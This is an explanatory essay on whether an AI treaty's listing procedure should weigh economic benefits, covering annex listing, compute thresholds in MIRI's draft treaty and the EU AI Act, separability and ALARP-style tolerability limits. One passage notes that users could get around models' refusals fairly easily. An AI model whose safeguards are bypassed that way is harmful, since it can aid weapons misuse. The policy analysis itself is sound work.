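# Should economic benefits count when an AI treaty decides which capabilities to list?

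## What a treaty listing decides and where benefits can enter

Many treaties that control dangerous things list them in an annex, separate from the main text. The main text holds the lasting rules on what states must do about a listed item, who may propose a new one, and how members vote. Member states can add to the annex at a regular meeting without renegotiating the treaty, and often without sending it back to every national parliament. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals and CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, both work this way. Lawyers call adding an item to such an annex *listing*.

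People who draft AI treaties have reason to want something similar, since AI changes faster than governments can ratify amendments. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which covers superintelligence, describes its numerical thresholds in its notes as guesses that would plausibly sit outside the treaty itself, much as each country settled the details of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a list that members can extend easily can also grow to cover things people value. An AI system that writes good software is useful to millions of people and, for the same reason, to some criminals. Whoever drafts the listing rules therefore has to decide whether a capability's economic and scientific value should affect the decision to list it, and if so, at which point.

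### How an item gets onto the list

Procedures differ from treaty to treaty, but most follow the same steps. A member state sends a proposal to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, with evidence that the item causes or could cause harm. The secretariat checks that the file is complete and passes it to a *review committee*, a group of experts who assess it against the treaty's criteria. The committee may ask for more information, send the proposal back or recommend listing. Its advice is usually not binding, but the criteria still matter a great deal because they define what the experts may consider. If the criteria mention only toxicity, a committee member who thinks a ban would ruin farmers has no formal way to raise that concern.

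The *conference of the parties*, the regular meeting of the member states, makes the decision. Some treaties let a large majority decide. Others require consensus, as the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals does for its list, so a single government can block a listing that every expert supports. A new listing normally takes effect after a waiting period, during which some treaties allow a state to declare that it will not accept the entry.

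Listing an item triggers a *control measure*, which is whatever the treaty obliges states to do about it. The measure may be as light as reporting who makes the item, or it may be a licence, an inspection or a ban. Some treaties attach the same measure to every listed item. Others have several annexes of different strictness, so the conference must choose which annex an item goes in as well as whether to list it.

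Most treaties also have ways to soften a control. An *exemption* keeps a particular use of a listed item lawful, usually for a limited time and on conditions. The conference can also review an entry later and loosen the control or remove the item, but states have to propose the change, and the control tends to stay as it is if no state pushes for one.

### Hazard, risk, benefit and general-purpose capability

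*Hazard* is a thing's potential to cause harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. Drain cleaner can blind a person, so it is hazardous even in a sealed bottle. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, under given conditions of use. The bottle poses little risk in a locked cupboard but much more on the floor of a house with a toddler. An AI system's ability to write malicious code is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can use the system, what safeguards its developer has built in and how well the likely victims defend themselves.

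*Benefit*, or value, is the good that people get from using a thing. The drain cleaner clears a blocked sink for a few euros, when a plumber would charge a hundred. A control measure rarely takes away all of this benefit, and the part it does take away is the *forgone value*. If the law makes the shop keep the bottle behind the counter, the forgone value is the minute that buyers lose. Arguments about regulation often confuse total benefit with forgone value, and people then cite a technology's enormous total value to object to a rule that would have its owner fill in a form once a year.

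A *general-purpose AI capability* is an ability of an AI system that serves many uses, some valuable and some dangerous. Writing software is a clear example, because a system that can build an order form for a bakery can also build a fake bank page that collects passwords, using nearly the same skill. This overlap makes such capabilities awkward to list. A drain cleaner manufacturer might find a milder chemical that does the same job, but nobody knows how to make an AI system that is excellent at building bakery websites and incapable of building fake bank pages. A developer can, however, train the system to refuse requests for fake bank pages, or restrict who may use it.

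### Four points at which value can enter

Economic benefits can affect a listing through the criteria for admission, the vote, the choice of control measure, and exemptions or removal. "Benefits should count" means something different at each stage.

Suppose a state proposes to list AI planning of chemical syntheses, in which a system works out the reactions and starting materials needed to make a given molecule. Drug companies use this capability to make candidate medicines sooner. A terrorist group could use it to find a way to make a nerve agent without any of the ingredients the police watch.

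**Benefits can enter through the criteria for listing.** A treaty could list a capability only if its danger outweighs its value. The review committee would then have to estimate the value of faster drug development and weigh it against the chance of a nerve agent attack. If the committee judged the value greater, the capability would stay off the list, and states would not even have to tell one another who runs such systems. A valuable enough capability would therefore fall outside the treaty altogether, however dangerous it was.

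Economic benefits can enter through the vote even if the criteria mention only danger. If the committee recommends listing a capability, delegates from countries with large pharmaceutical industries may still vote no. They need not publish an estimate of the value at stake, and they can give some other reason for the vote. The treaty cannot fully prevent this, since governments vote as they like, but it can set the majority required and oblige objectors to explain themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that some countries benefit more than others from faster AI development, and it is reasonable to expect the no votes to come disproportionately from them.

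**The choice of control measure.** Here the conference lists the capability on the evidence of danger and then decides what listing should require, so benefits can justify a lighter control but cannot keep the capability off the list. A ban would take away everything the drug companies gain from the tool. A licence for laboratories that record who uses it, and for what, would preserve most of that gain and still restrict the terrorist group. The relevant figure is how much more value would be lost under the ban than under the licence.

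**Exemptions or removal.** Finally, once the conference has imposed the ban, a group of drug companies might ask for a five-year exemption and offer to log every query. Benefits count here, but only for the use the applicants name, and the applicants have to prove them while the ban holds for everyone else. Removing the capability from the list would lift the ban for everyone. The conference might do this because developers had found a reliable way to block nerve agents, which is a finding about danger. Or it might decide that the medicines lost to the control were worth more than the protection it gave. It would then be basing the listing on benefits after all, though some years later and with better evidence.

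These distinctions resolve some of the disagreement. Under *hazard-only listing*, only evidence of danger decides whether an item goes on the list (despite the name, evidence of risk counts too). Someone who supports that rule can still let value shape the control measure and the exemptions. A *two-stage procedure* does this by judging danger alone first and considering economic and social effects afterwards. Disagreement remains over capabilities that are both very dangerous and very valuable, because only the criteria and the vote can leave such a capability with no international control.

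How much this disagreement matters depends on how the treaty is drafted. If listing a capability automatically bans it, governments that fear for their industries have to fight over whether it is listed, because the treaty allows no lighter control. If the treaty has graded measures, those governments can ask for a lighter control instead. AI proposals already include simple versions of such measures. The draft agreement on superintelligence in *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, sets one threshold above which states prohibit the training of AI systems and another above which they monitor it.

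### International agreements on AI in December 2026

No AI treaty with a revisable list of capabilities is known to be in force, so the debate about listing rules concerns proposals. States have made one binding treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, after negotiations that also included the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States and Japan. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

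The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21, according to a separate notice (Council of Europe, 2026). Since the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, includes Albania's signature of June 2026 but gives no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification, which suggests that too few states had ratified the convention by then. Its entry into force would not settle anything about listing, because the convention has no annex of controlled capabilities. It obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

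In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established two bodies that resemble parts of a listing procedure: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to build agreement among governments. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report. The panel is something like a review committee and the Dialogue something like a conference of the parties, but there is no list for the panel to advise on, and the Dialogue has no vote to hold. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the recent calls for a slowdown were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He said the only occasion for giving the two bodies more power is a review in 2027 or 2028, and even then he spoke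 of work on norms and principles, which is far short of binding controls. Member states can put an AI resolution to the General Assembly at any time, and both the United States and China have done so.

Talks between the United States and China matter more to any treaty's prospects because the two countries host so much of the industry it would control. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held a first AI dialogue in September. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned another dialogue for November.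 Wu (2026), in the Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, arguing that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.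 relations* (2026), published by China's official news agency Xinhua, does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Trump's warning about innovation is an argument from benefits, and he made it against international rules in general, before any list existed. The one substantive restraint that Bessent reported concerns military decisions, where a promise to keep a human involved costs the AI industry very little. Bessent said this restraint had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. The evidence is thin, but it fits the expectation that governments will accept restraint most easily where the lost benefits are small.

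Scholars have gone further than the governments. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), in the law and policy journal *Just Security*, argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that constraints on developing and deploying such systems can allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The second claim matters because if inspectors cannot tell a licensed drug laboratory from an unlicensed one, the licence in the example above is useless. The conference would then have to choose between a ban and no restriction, and the argument about economic value would return to whether the capability should be listed at all.

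An earlier proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would require strict oversight of any AI development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were "unacceptable". An institute might call a risk unacceptable because it exceeds a fixed limit, or because the expected benefits are too small to justify it. These two readings would lead to opposite decisions about a capability that is both dangerous and very valuable.

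## Choosing what to list and how much value goes with it

Before a review committee can weigh a capability's danger or value, the drafters have to decide what an entry on the list covers. For AI planning of chemical syntheses, the entry could cover one narrow ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It could cover any model that has this ability, along with everything else the model does. Or it could cover every training run above a certain size, because large runs tend to produce models with such abilities.

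All three entries aim at the same danger, but they put very different amounts of value at stake. Nerve agents have no legitimate market, so society loses little from a rule against the narrow ability if states can enforce it precisely. A ban on the model also takes it away from the drug companies and the bakery that used it to build an order form. A ban on large training runs also prevents future models, including some that would have been harmless. Choosing which unit to list therefore settles much of the argument about benefits before anyone estimates them.

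### An ability, a model or a training run

The most direct thing for a treaty to list is a narrow ability at a stated level, because people fear the ability itself. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it.

Testing a finished model is also hard. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, small changes to a test's wording can significantly change a model's score, and a high score is ambiguous. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be useless to a terrorist, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The paper cites a suggestion for a more convincing test, a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create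 a bioweapon. A treaty could define a listed ability by the result of such a trial, but each trial would take time and could start only once the model existed.

A whole model is easier to identify, since it has a name and an owner. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and puts extra duties on the provider. But models are also easy to copy and alter. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and rename it, so a treaty that lists models has to specify when a variant counts as a new model.

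Most treaty proposals list training runs. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and a developer can estimate the total beforehand from the chips and time it plans to use. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The chips are expensive and come from a handful of companies, so governments have something physical to track. But governments can't tell from the number of operations what a model is for.

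### The draft agreement on superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how a training threshold affects economic value. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but since nobody can confidently predict that, they limit the number of operations used in training instead.

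Under the draft, states prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. A technical body can revise these numbers, subject to a veto by the United States or China, so the thresholds work much like entries on a revisable list. MIRI's summary of May 2026 repeats these figures. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years.

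These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above 10^24 in mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 21 times as much compute as the limit allows, and xAI's Grok-3 about 460 times. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23, most of which would have fallen in the monitored band. It also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If the draft took effect today, the leading developers could not train their next general-purpose models in anything like the usual way.

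The threshold would also cover models with no obvious connection to superintelligence. According to Epoch AI, Meta's video generator Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25 operations, several times the limit.

The draft tries to preserve current, safe uses of AI. People may continue to run existing models, and inspectors check only that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Developers may train an old model further with up to 10^23 operations. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. The technical body can also authorise carve-outs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities, even above 10^24 operations. In the related draft from If Anyone Builds It, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. Both texts allow carve-outs for activities they don't name only if those activities are found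 to be safe, so economic value alone would not be enough.

So most of the lost value would have come from models that do not exist yet. A hospital would keep its current AI system but not get the better one that would have replaced it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, and accept this because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. A reader who thinks that risk is much lower will see the same threshold as giving up a lot of benefit for the risk it averts.

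The draft can leave uses of existing models alone only while those models are fairly safe. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, still treated them as safe enough in August 2026. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and he notes that companies are racing to automate AI research. Once someone has trained such a model, states would have to monitor how people use it, including on small clusters of chips. They would then have to control uses that the draft now leaves alone, so adopting the same agreement later would mean giving up more value.

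The way states revise a threshold matters as much as its starting level. A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time so that they cover only a few systems at the frontier. Barnett argues that states would instead have to keep lowering the threshold to keep dangerous models from falling below it, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. The draft restricts research on such algorithms partly for this reason. Raising the threshold protects more value, but it also permits increasingly capable models.

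### A threshold that triggers an examination

The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* also sets its threshold in computing power, but the consequence of crossing it is milder. The developer must have its model, security and management audited. The AI safety institutes test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and the state must enforce any pause they call for. The proposal leaves the institutes to set the threshold and to add other measures if computing power proves too crude.

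If Meta wanted to train another Movie Gen, it would need a carve-out under MIRI's draft before starting. The conditional treaty would let it start, go through the audits and finish, so the value lost would be the cost of the audits plus any delay.

An error in setting the threshold therefore does less economic damage under the conditional treaty, which is useful because nobody knows the right number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed limit, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed every listed model for which Epoch gives an estimate, and a limit of 10^24 would have allowed none of them. Drafters of a ban have to choose within this thousandfold range with little evidence. If exceeding the threshold leads to an audit instead,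 setting it too low mostly wastes the auditors' time.

The conditional treaty gives up certainty about when to stop, because the decision to pause depends on tests that, by the paper's own account, cannot establish that a model is safe. Barnett adds that a state that trains a dangerous model and then deletes it cannot prove to a rival that no copy survives. Testing during development answers part of this objection, since the institutes could halt a run at the first warning signs, but only if the tests detect them. Whether the conditional treaty is better depends mainly on how far one trusts the tests, and the case for relying on them when extinction is a risk is weak at present.

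### Separating the useful ability from the dangerous one

Drafters would not face this trade-off if they could remove the danger and keep the value. *Separability* is the extent to which a control can do this. The danger and value of chemicals are often largely separable. For example, refrigerators once used CFCs, which cool well because they boil at a low temperature. CFCs damage the ozone layer because they contain chlorine, which refrigerators do not need. When governments restricted CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers switched to other fluids that also kept food cold.

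An AI system that plans chemical syntheses would find a route to a nerve agent in the same way as it finds one to a medicine, so it has no equivalent of the chlorine. The problem is at least as bad for finding software vulnerabilities, because the person fixing a program and the person attacking it can ask exactly the same question. Drafters can still try to separate the uses by defining the entry more narrowly, limiting who has access or regulating what people do with the model.

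Narrower definitions work well for specialised systems. A model that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car will not write malicious code, so exempting it reduces safety very little. A size threshold can sometimes exempt specialised systems without having to define them. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in biology, audio generation and game playing and found none, so a threshold at that level would not have affected those fields.

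Lower thresholds lose this advantage. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing power that attackers would need for several harmful campaigns with what ordinary users need for work such as protein structure prediction, call transcription and spam detection. It finds that a threshold low enough to block the attacks would significantly disrupt the ordinary work. A definition doesn't help much with general-purpose models either, because a company can describe a large training run as a drug discovery project, and somebody then has to decide whether the model will also be good at other tasks.

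Access limits restrict who can use a capability. Licensing users of the synthesis planner works only while the model stays on its developer's servers, because people can run it without a licence once the weights are public. Scher and colleagues concede that states cannot stop people from using the many large models whose weights developers have already released, and their draft aims only to prevent major modifications. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few, so users don't need a huge facility.

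Rules on use address the harm most directly, but there is little experience with them. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing laws and policies with computing thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty for running a model after training. Companies watch for customers who seek help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. They also observed in 2025 that users could get around a model's refusals fairly easily. A treaty that relied only on rules about use would depend on safeguards that have often failed.

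### Narrow entries or broad ones

Narrow entries preserve the most value, but the treaty's members have to define each ability precisely enough that laboratories in Washington and Beijing reach the same conclusion about the same model, and they have to repeat the tests as models change. A broad training threshold is much simpler to write. Inspectors can check it by finding the chips and seeing what they are doing, without agreeing on what the finished model can do.

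That advantage is still partly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current rules rely on figures developers report themselves, which no government can independently verify. Developers may also be able to stay below a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's output, or by spreading a run across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hidden facilities become harder to detect as the threshold falls. A low threshold can therefore catch a lot of harmless work and still be hard to enforce against determined cheaters.

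Researchers disagree about which unit is better. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support computing thresholds, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures such as test results. The last position makes most sense for a treaty with graded control measures. A duty to report large training runs would mean some paperwork for a video company, so the unit can be broad. A ban on the same runs would stop the company from making its product, so drafters who want a ban should either define the dangerous ability narrowly enough to exclude that product or be prepared to argue that the danger justifies losing it.

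## Deciding whether hazard alone should be enough

Once the drafters know what an entry covers, they have to decide what evidence is enough to list it. Under hazard-only listing, they would not consider economic benefits such as the medicines that drug companies find by using AI to plan chemical syntheses. The rival view is that these benefits should count. There are good arguments for both positions, though several support narrower conclusions than their advocates want.

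### The case for looking only at danger

The most practical argument for considering hazard alone is that hazard is easier to test than economic benefit. Chemists can try out a synthesis planner and see whether it finds a workable route to a dangerous molecule. Nobody can test how many medicines it will produce over the next ten years, because that depends on drug trials that haven't started and competitors that don't exist yet. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, find that tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of the risk it poses. They therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capabilities for now.

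But this argument for using hazard doesn't extend to risk. A test shows what the planner could do if misused, but whether a terrorist group will get access, follow the instructions and evade the police also has to be forecast, and such forecasts are poor. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about the models, and governments, which know about the terrorists. Leaving likelihood out avoids the forecast, but they warn that it can make limits too strict, since criminals may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Some benefits are also easier to measure than this risk. For example, a drug company can count the months the planner saved on its last ten projects. The evidence supports starting with a capability test, but it doesn't justify ignoring economic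 value altogether.

Another argument is that chemists on a review committee are qualified to judge whether a synthesis would work, but have no special authority to decide how much danger a faster cure for malaria would justify. Voters who dislike their answer also can't remove them. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if a treaty loosened its controls only when a council of AI safety experts approved, governments might find the council more cautious than they were, or less worried about unemployment and more worried about rogue AI. They would see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join.

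Deciding whether a capability is "dangerous enough to list" already involves a trade-off. The chemists might report that the planner raises an untrained person's chance of making the nerve agent from 1% to 3%, but they can't determine from chemistry whether 3% is too much. States have to settle that in the criteria before the committee can apply them. How much a licence would cost the drug industry, however, is a factual question for economists. It makes sense to keep that question away from the chemists, but the conference still needs someone to answer it.

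Some supporters of hazard-only listing argue on moral grounds that certain risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Governments and companies have used similar language. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) report in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds too. The moral argument is most convincing for human extinction, which would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

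The case for an absolute rule weakens as the category of intolerable risks grows. Raman and colleagues include economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" in their definition. Television altered norms in ways that many people found unwelcome, but hardly anyone thinks it should have been ruled out whatever its benefits. Likelihood also matters, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster can't be enough to rule out a technology. An absolute rule is therefore defensible only for a few extreme harms, and only above a stated likelihood. The Seoul promise also applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. A synthesis planner that anyone can download might pose an intolerable risk, while the same planner behind a strict licence might not. Even an intolerable risk is therefore a reason to list and control the planner before considering a ban.

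One argument for listing capabilities by hazard alone is that states can consider economic value later, if someone proposes a ban. If listing only obliges states to report who runs synthesis planners, drug companies lose almost nothing, and the committee has little reason to ask what the planners are worth. This argument works only if the treaty has graded control measures. If listing led automatically to a ban, like the one above MIRI's upper training threshold, there would be no later stage at which to consider value. Even a graded treaty has to oblige the conference to consider value before it tightens a control, or the conference may never do so. Listing may also do some damage by itself if investors and universities start to avoid anything on the list.

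### The case for counting value

Suppose the planner would bring a malaria drug to patients two years sooner, and the drug would save 50,000 lives a year. A control that cancelled this head start would lead to 100,000 more deaths. These deaths would be as real as those caused by a nerve agent, although nobody would know the victims' names and no minister would have to resign over them. Delay would also slow later research, because researchers build on one another's discoveries. Governments are likely to think the stakes are high. Finke assumes that states negotiating a limit on AI would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth.

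The size of this loss depends on the control. A licence that held up the drug by three weeks would lead to nearly 3,000 deaths, which is a good reason to issue licences faster but not to leave the planner off the list. Humanity can also recover from a delay, since the drug still arrives, but it couldn't recover from extinction. Most dangerous capabilities don't threaten extinction, though. If the worst realistic outcome is an attack that kills 5,000 people, a treaty that never considered 100,000 deaths from malaria would be hard to defend.

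AI may also reduce other dangers. The planner that finds a nerve agent might also find its antidote, and software that detects security holes helps the people who repair them. Other industries sometimes accept a risk for this reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if other risks have been reduced by at least as much. A committee that counted only the new danger might recommend controls that left people less safe overall.

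Hazard-only listing can still account for benefits that reduce the hazard. An antidote makes nerve agent attacks less deadly, so a committee that assesses risk should consider it. A new heart drug also saves lives, but it does nothing for someone who has inhaled a nerve agent, and the two sides disagree about whether it should count. Ziosi and colleagues report little research on how to add up AI's very different risks, and they find it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Drafters can avoid most of this problem by letting the committee count only reductions in the same kind of harm. The conference could still consider the heart drug later, when it chooses the control.

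A more fundamental objection is that hazard-only listing still counts benefits, but implicitly. Any threshold above zero accepts some danger, and people usually accept danger only in return for something. When American nuclear regulators decided how much risk from power stations was acceptable, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. That comparison assumes people want electricity, so the limit depends on a benefit even though it appears to concern only danger.

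The limits also differ too much to be purely scientific. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British safety authority considers one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office considers one in a billion unacceptable. The Swiss office thus rejects a risk a thousand times smaller than one the British authority accepts, and toxicology can't determine which of them is right.

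Supporters of hazard-only listing should concede this point, but they can still defend counting benefits once, in advance. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when regulators define a limit, and that the common advice to ignore them seems to apply when someone uses the limit to judge a particular activity. Fixing the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company with a finished product to persuade itself that whatever risk the product poses is acceptable. But states can't allow in advance for a benefit that nobody has imagined, so a treaty with fixed limits needs a date for reviewing them.

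Finally, a list that ignores economic benefits may drive away the states whose membership matters most. A treaty without the United States or China would control little, and President Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a US refusal easy to imagine. Finke considers an agreement whose members have no technical means of halting one another's AI development. In that case, members comply mainly out of concern for their reputation, and a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves too little room for its own judgement. Under those conditions, one very unwelcome listing could lead a major member to leave.

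States accept burdensome controls when they believe in the danger. Finke gives the example of international nuclear inspections, which governments might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. If governments don't believe in a danger, a value test mostly gives them a respectable reason to refuse controls, and gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits. A value test might keep every state in the treaty by leaving the most valuable capabilities uncontrolled, but some of those would also be the most dangerous. The risk of losing members is therefore a better argument for lighter controls and generous exemptions than for a value test in the listing criteria.

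### An upper limit, with trade-offs below it

Regulators of nuclear power stations and other dangerous industries have faced the same conflict. A common compromise, known as *tolerability*, is to set two levels of risk. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce, and one below the lower level is accepted without further effort. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the extra safety. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

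An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the operator reject a safety measure that cost one euro more than it was worth. Under ALARP, the operator can reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This suits AI better than an even balance does. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor tool where uncertainty is high and many of the harms are difficult to quantify, and a rule that leans towards safety leaves some room for error.

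Here is how tolerability might work for the synthesis planner, with invented numbers. The conference decides to tolerate at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a mass poisoning from any listed capability. Experts put the chance at one in 200 if anyone can use the planner. States therefore have to control it, even if it would cure malaria. Licensing the laboratories that use it would reduce the chance to one in 5,000 and delay each project by a few weeks.

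The risk is now below the upper limit, so the conference can now consider economic costs. Keeping a log of every query would halve the remaining risk for very little money, so the conference requires it. Retraining the planner to forget most of its chemistry would halve the risk again, but it would stop the planner from finding medicines. The conference can reasonably call that loss grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk and settle for the licence and the logs. If nothing short of a ban had brought the risk below one in 1,000, the conference would have had to impose the ban, whatever the evidence about medicines.

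This combines the two positions by setting a limit that no benefit can override, as supporters of hazard-only listing want, and weighing benefits below it, as their opponents want. A treaty that borrows the idea should explicitly count forgone benefits alongside the money, time and effort that a safety measure takes. ALARP traditionally concerns those three, and a medicine that nobody discovers doesn't obviously belong under any of them.

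The conference would also have to decide how much stricter to be about larger disasters. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, the yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people can be at most 10^-5 / *N*^2. The limit is therefore one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. A limit based only on the average number of deaths would have been one in 10 million for the larger accident. A similar rule in an AI treaty would be very strict about engineered pandemics and fairly lenient about fake bank pages.

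A treaty could also apply the limit to each capability or to all of them together. The American rules for rocket launches once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. If an AI treaty has a separate limit for each capability, the total risk it permits grows with every new entry on the list.

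The main weakness of tolerability is that it depends on risk estimates, which are still unreliable for AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to use it anyway. One first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how a capability could lead to harm, and then identifies the level of capability at which the risk would become too great. That level becomes the trigger, which evaluators can test for. In a treaty, the conference would decide how much risk is acceptable, and it could legitimately consider economic benefits when doing so. The review committee would carry out the remaining steps and should not consider those benefits.

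Koessler and colleagues caution that risk estimates should inform the choice of trigger but aren't good enough to determine it. They also advise a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. An upper limit for AI would therefore be a rough judgement expressed as a number. It would still be useful, because without it the committee would have to decide for itself how much risk is too much.

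### The EU AI Act's two answers

The EU's AI Act defines two categories that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend. Benefit is a criterion for only one of them.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use if it falls within an area the annex already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria when it judges the risk. Most concern harm, including how severe it could be, whether people can opt out and whether the harm can be reversed. The tenth is the magnitude and likelihood of the benefit to individuals, groups or society at large, including possible improvements in product safety.

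Article 7 oddly counts a tool's benefits when determining how risky it is. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty does so however much time it saves the employer. The article doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so a large benefit could decide whether a use is listed or make no difference. Treaty drafters who want benefits to count shouldn't copy this arrangement, since it can hide whether a use stayed off the list because the danger was small or the benefit was large.

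Benefit has less influence when the Commission wants to remove a use from the list. The Commission applies the same criteria to decide whether the use still poses significant risks, but removal must also not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and no amount of benefit can offset such a reduction.

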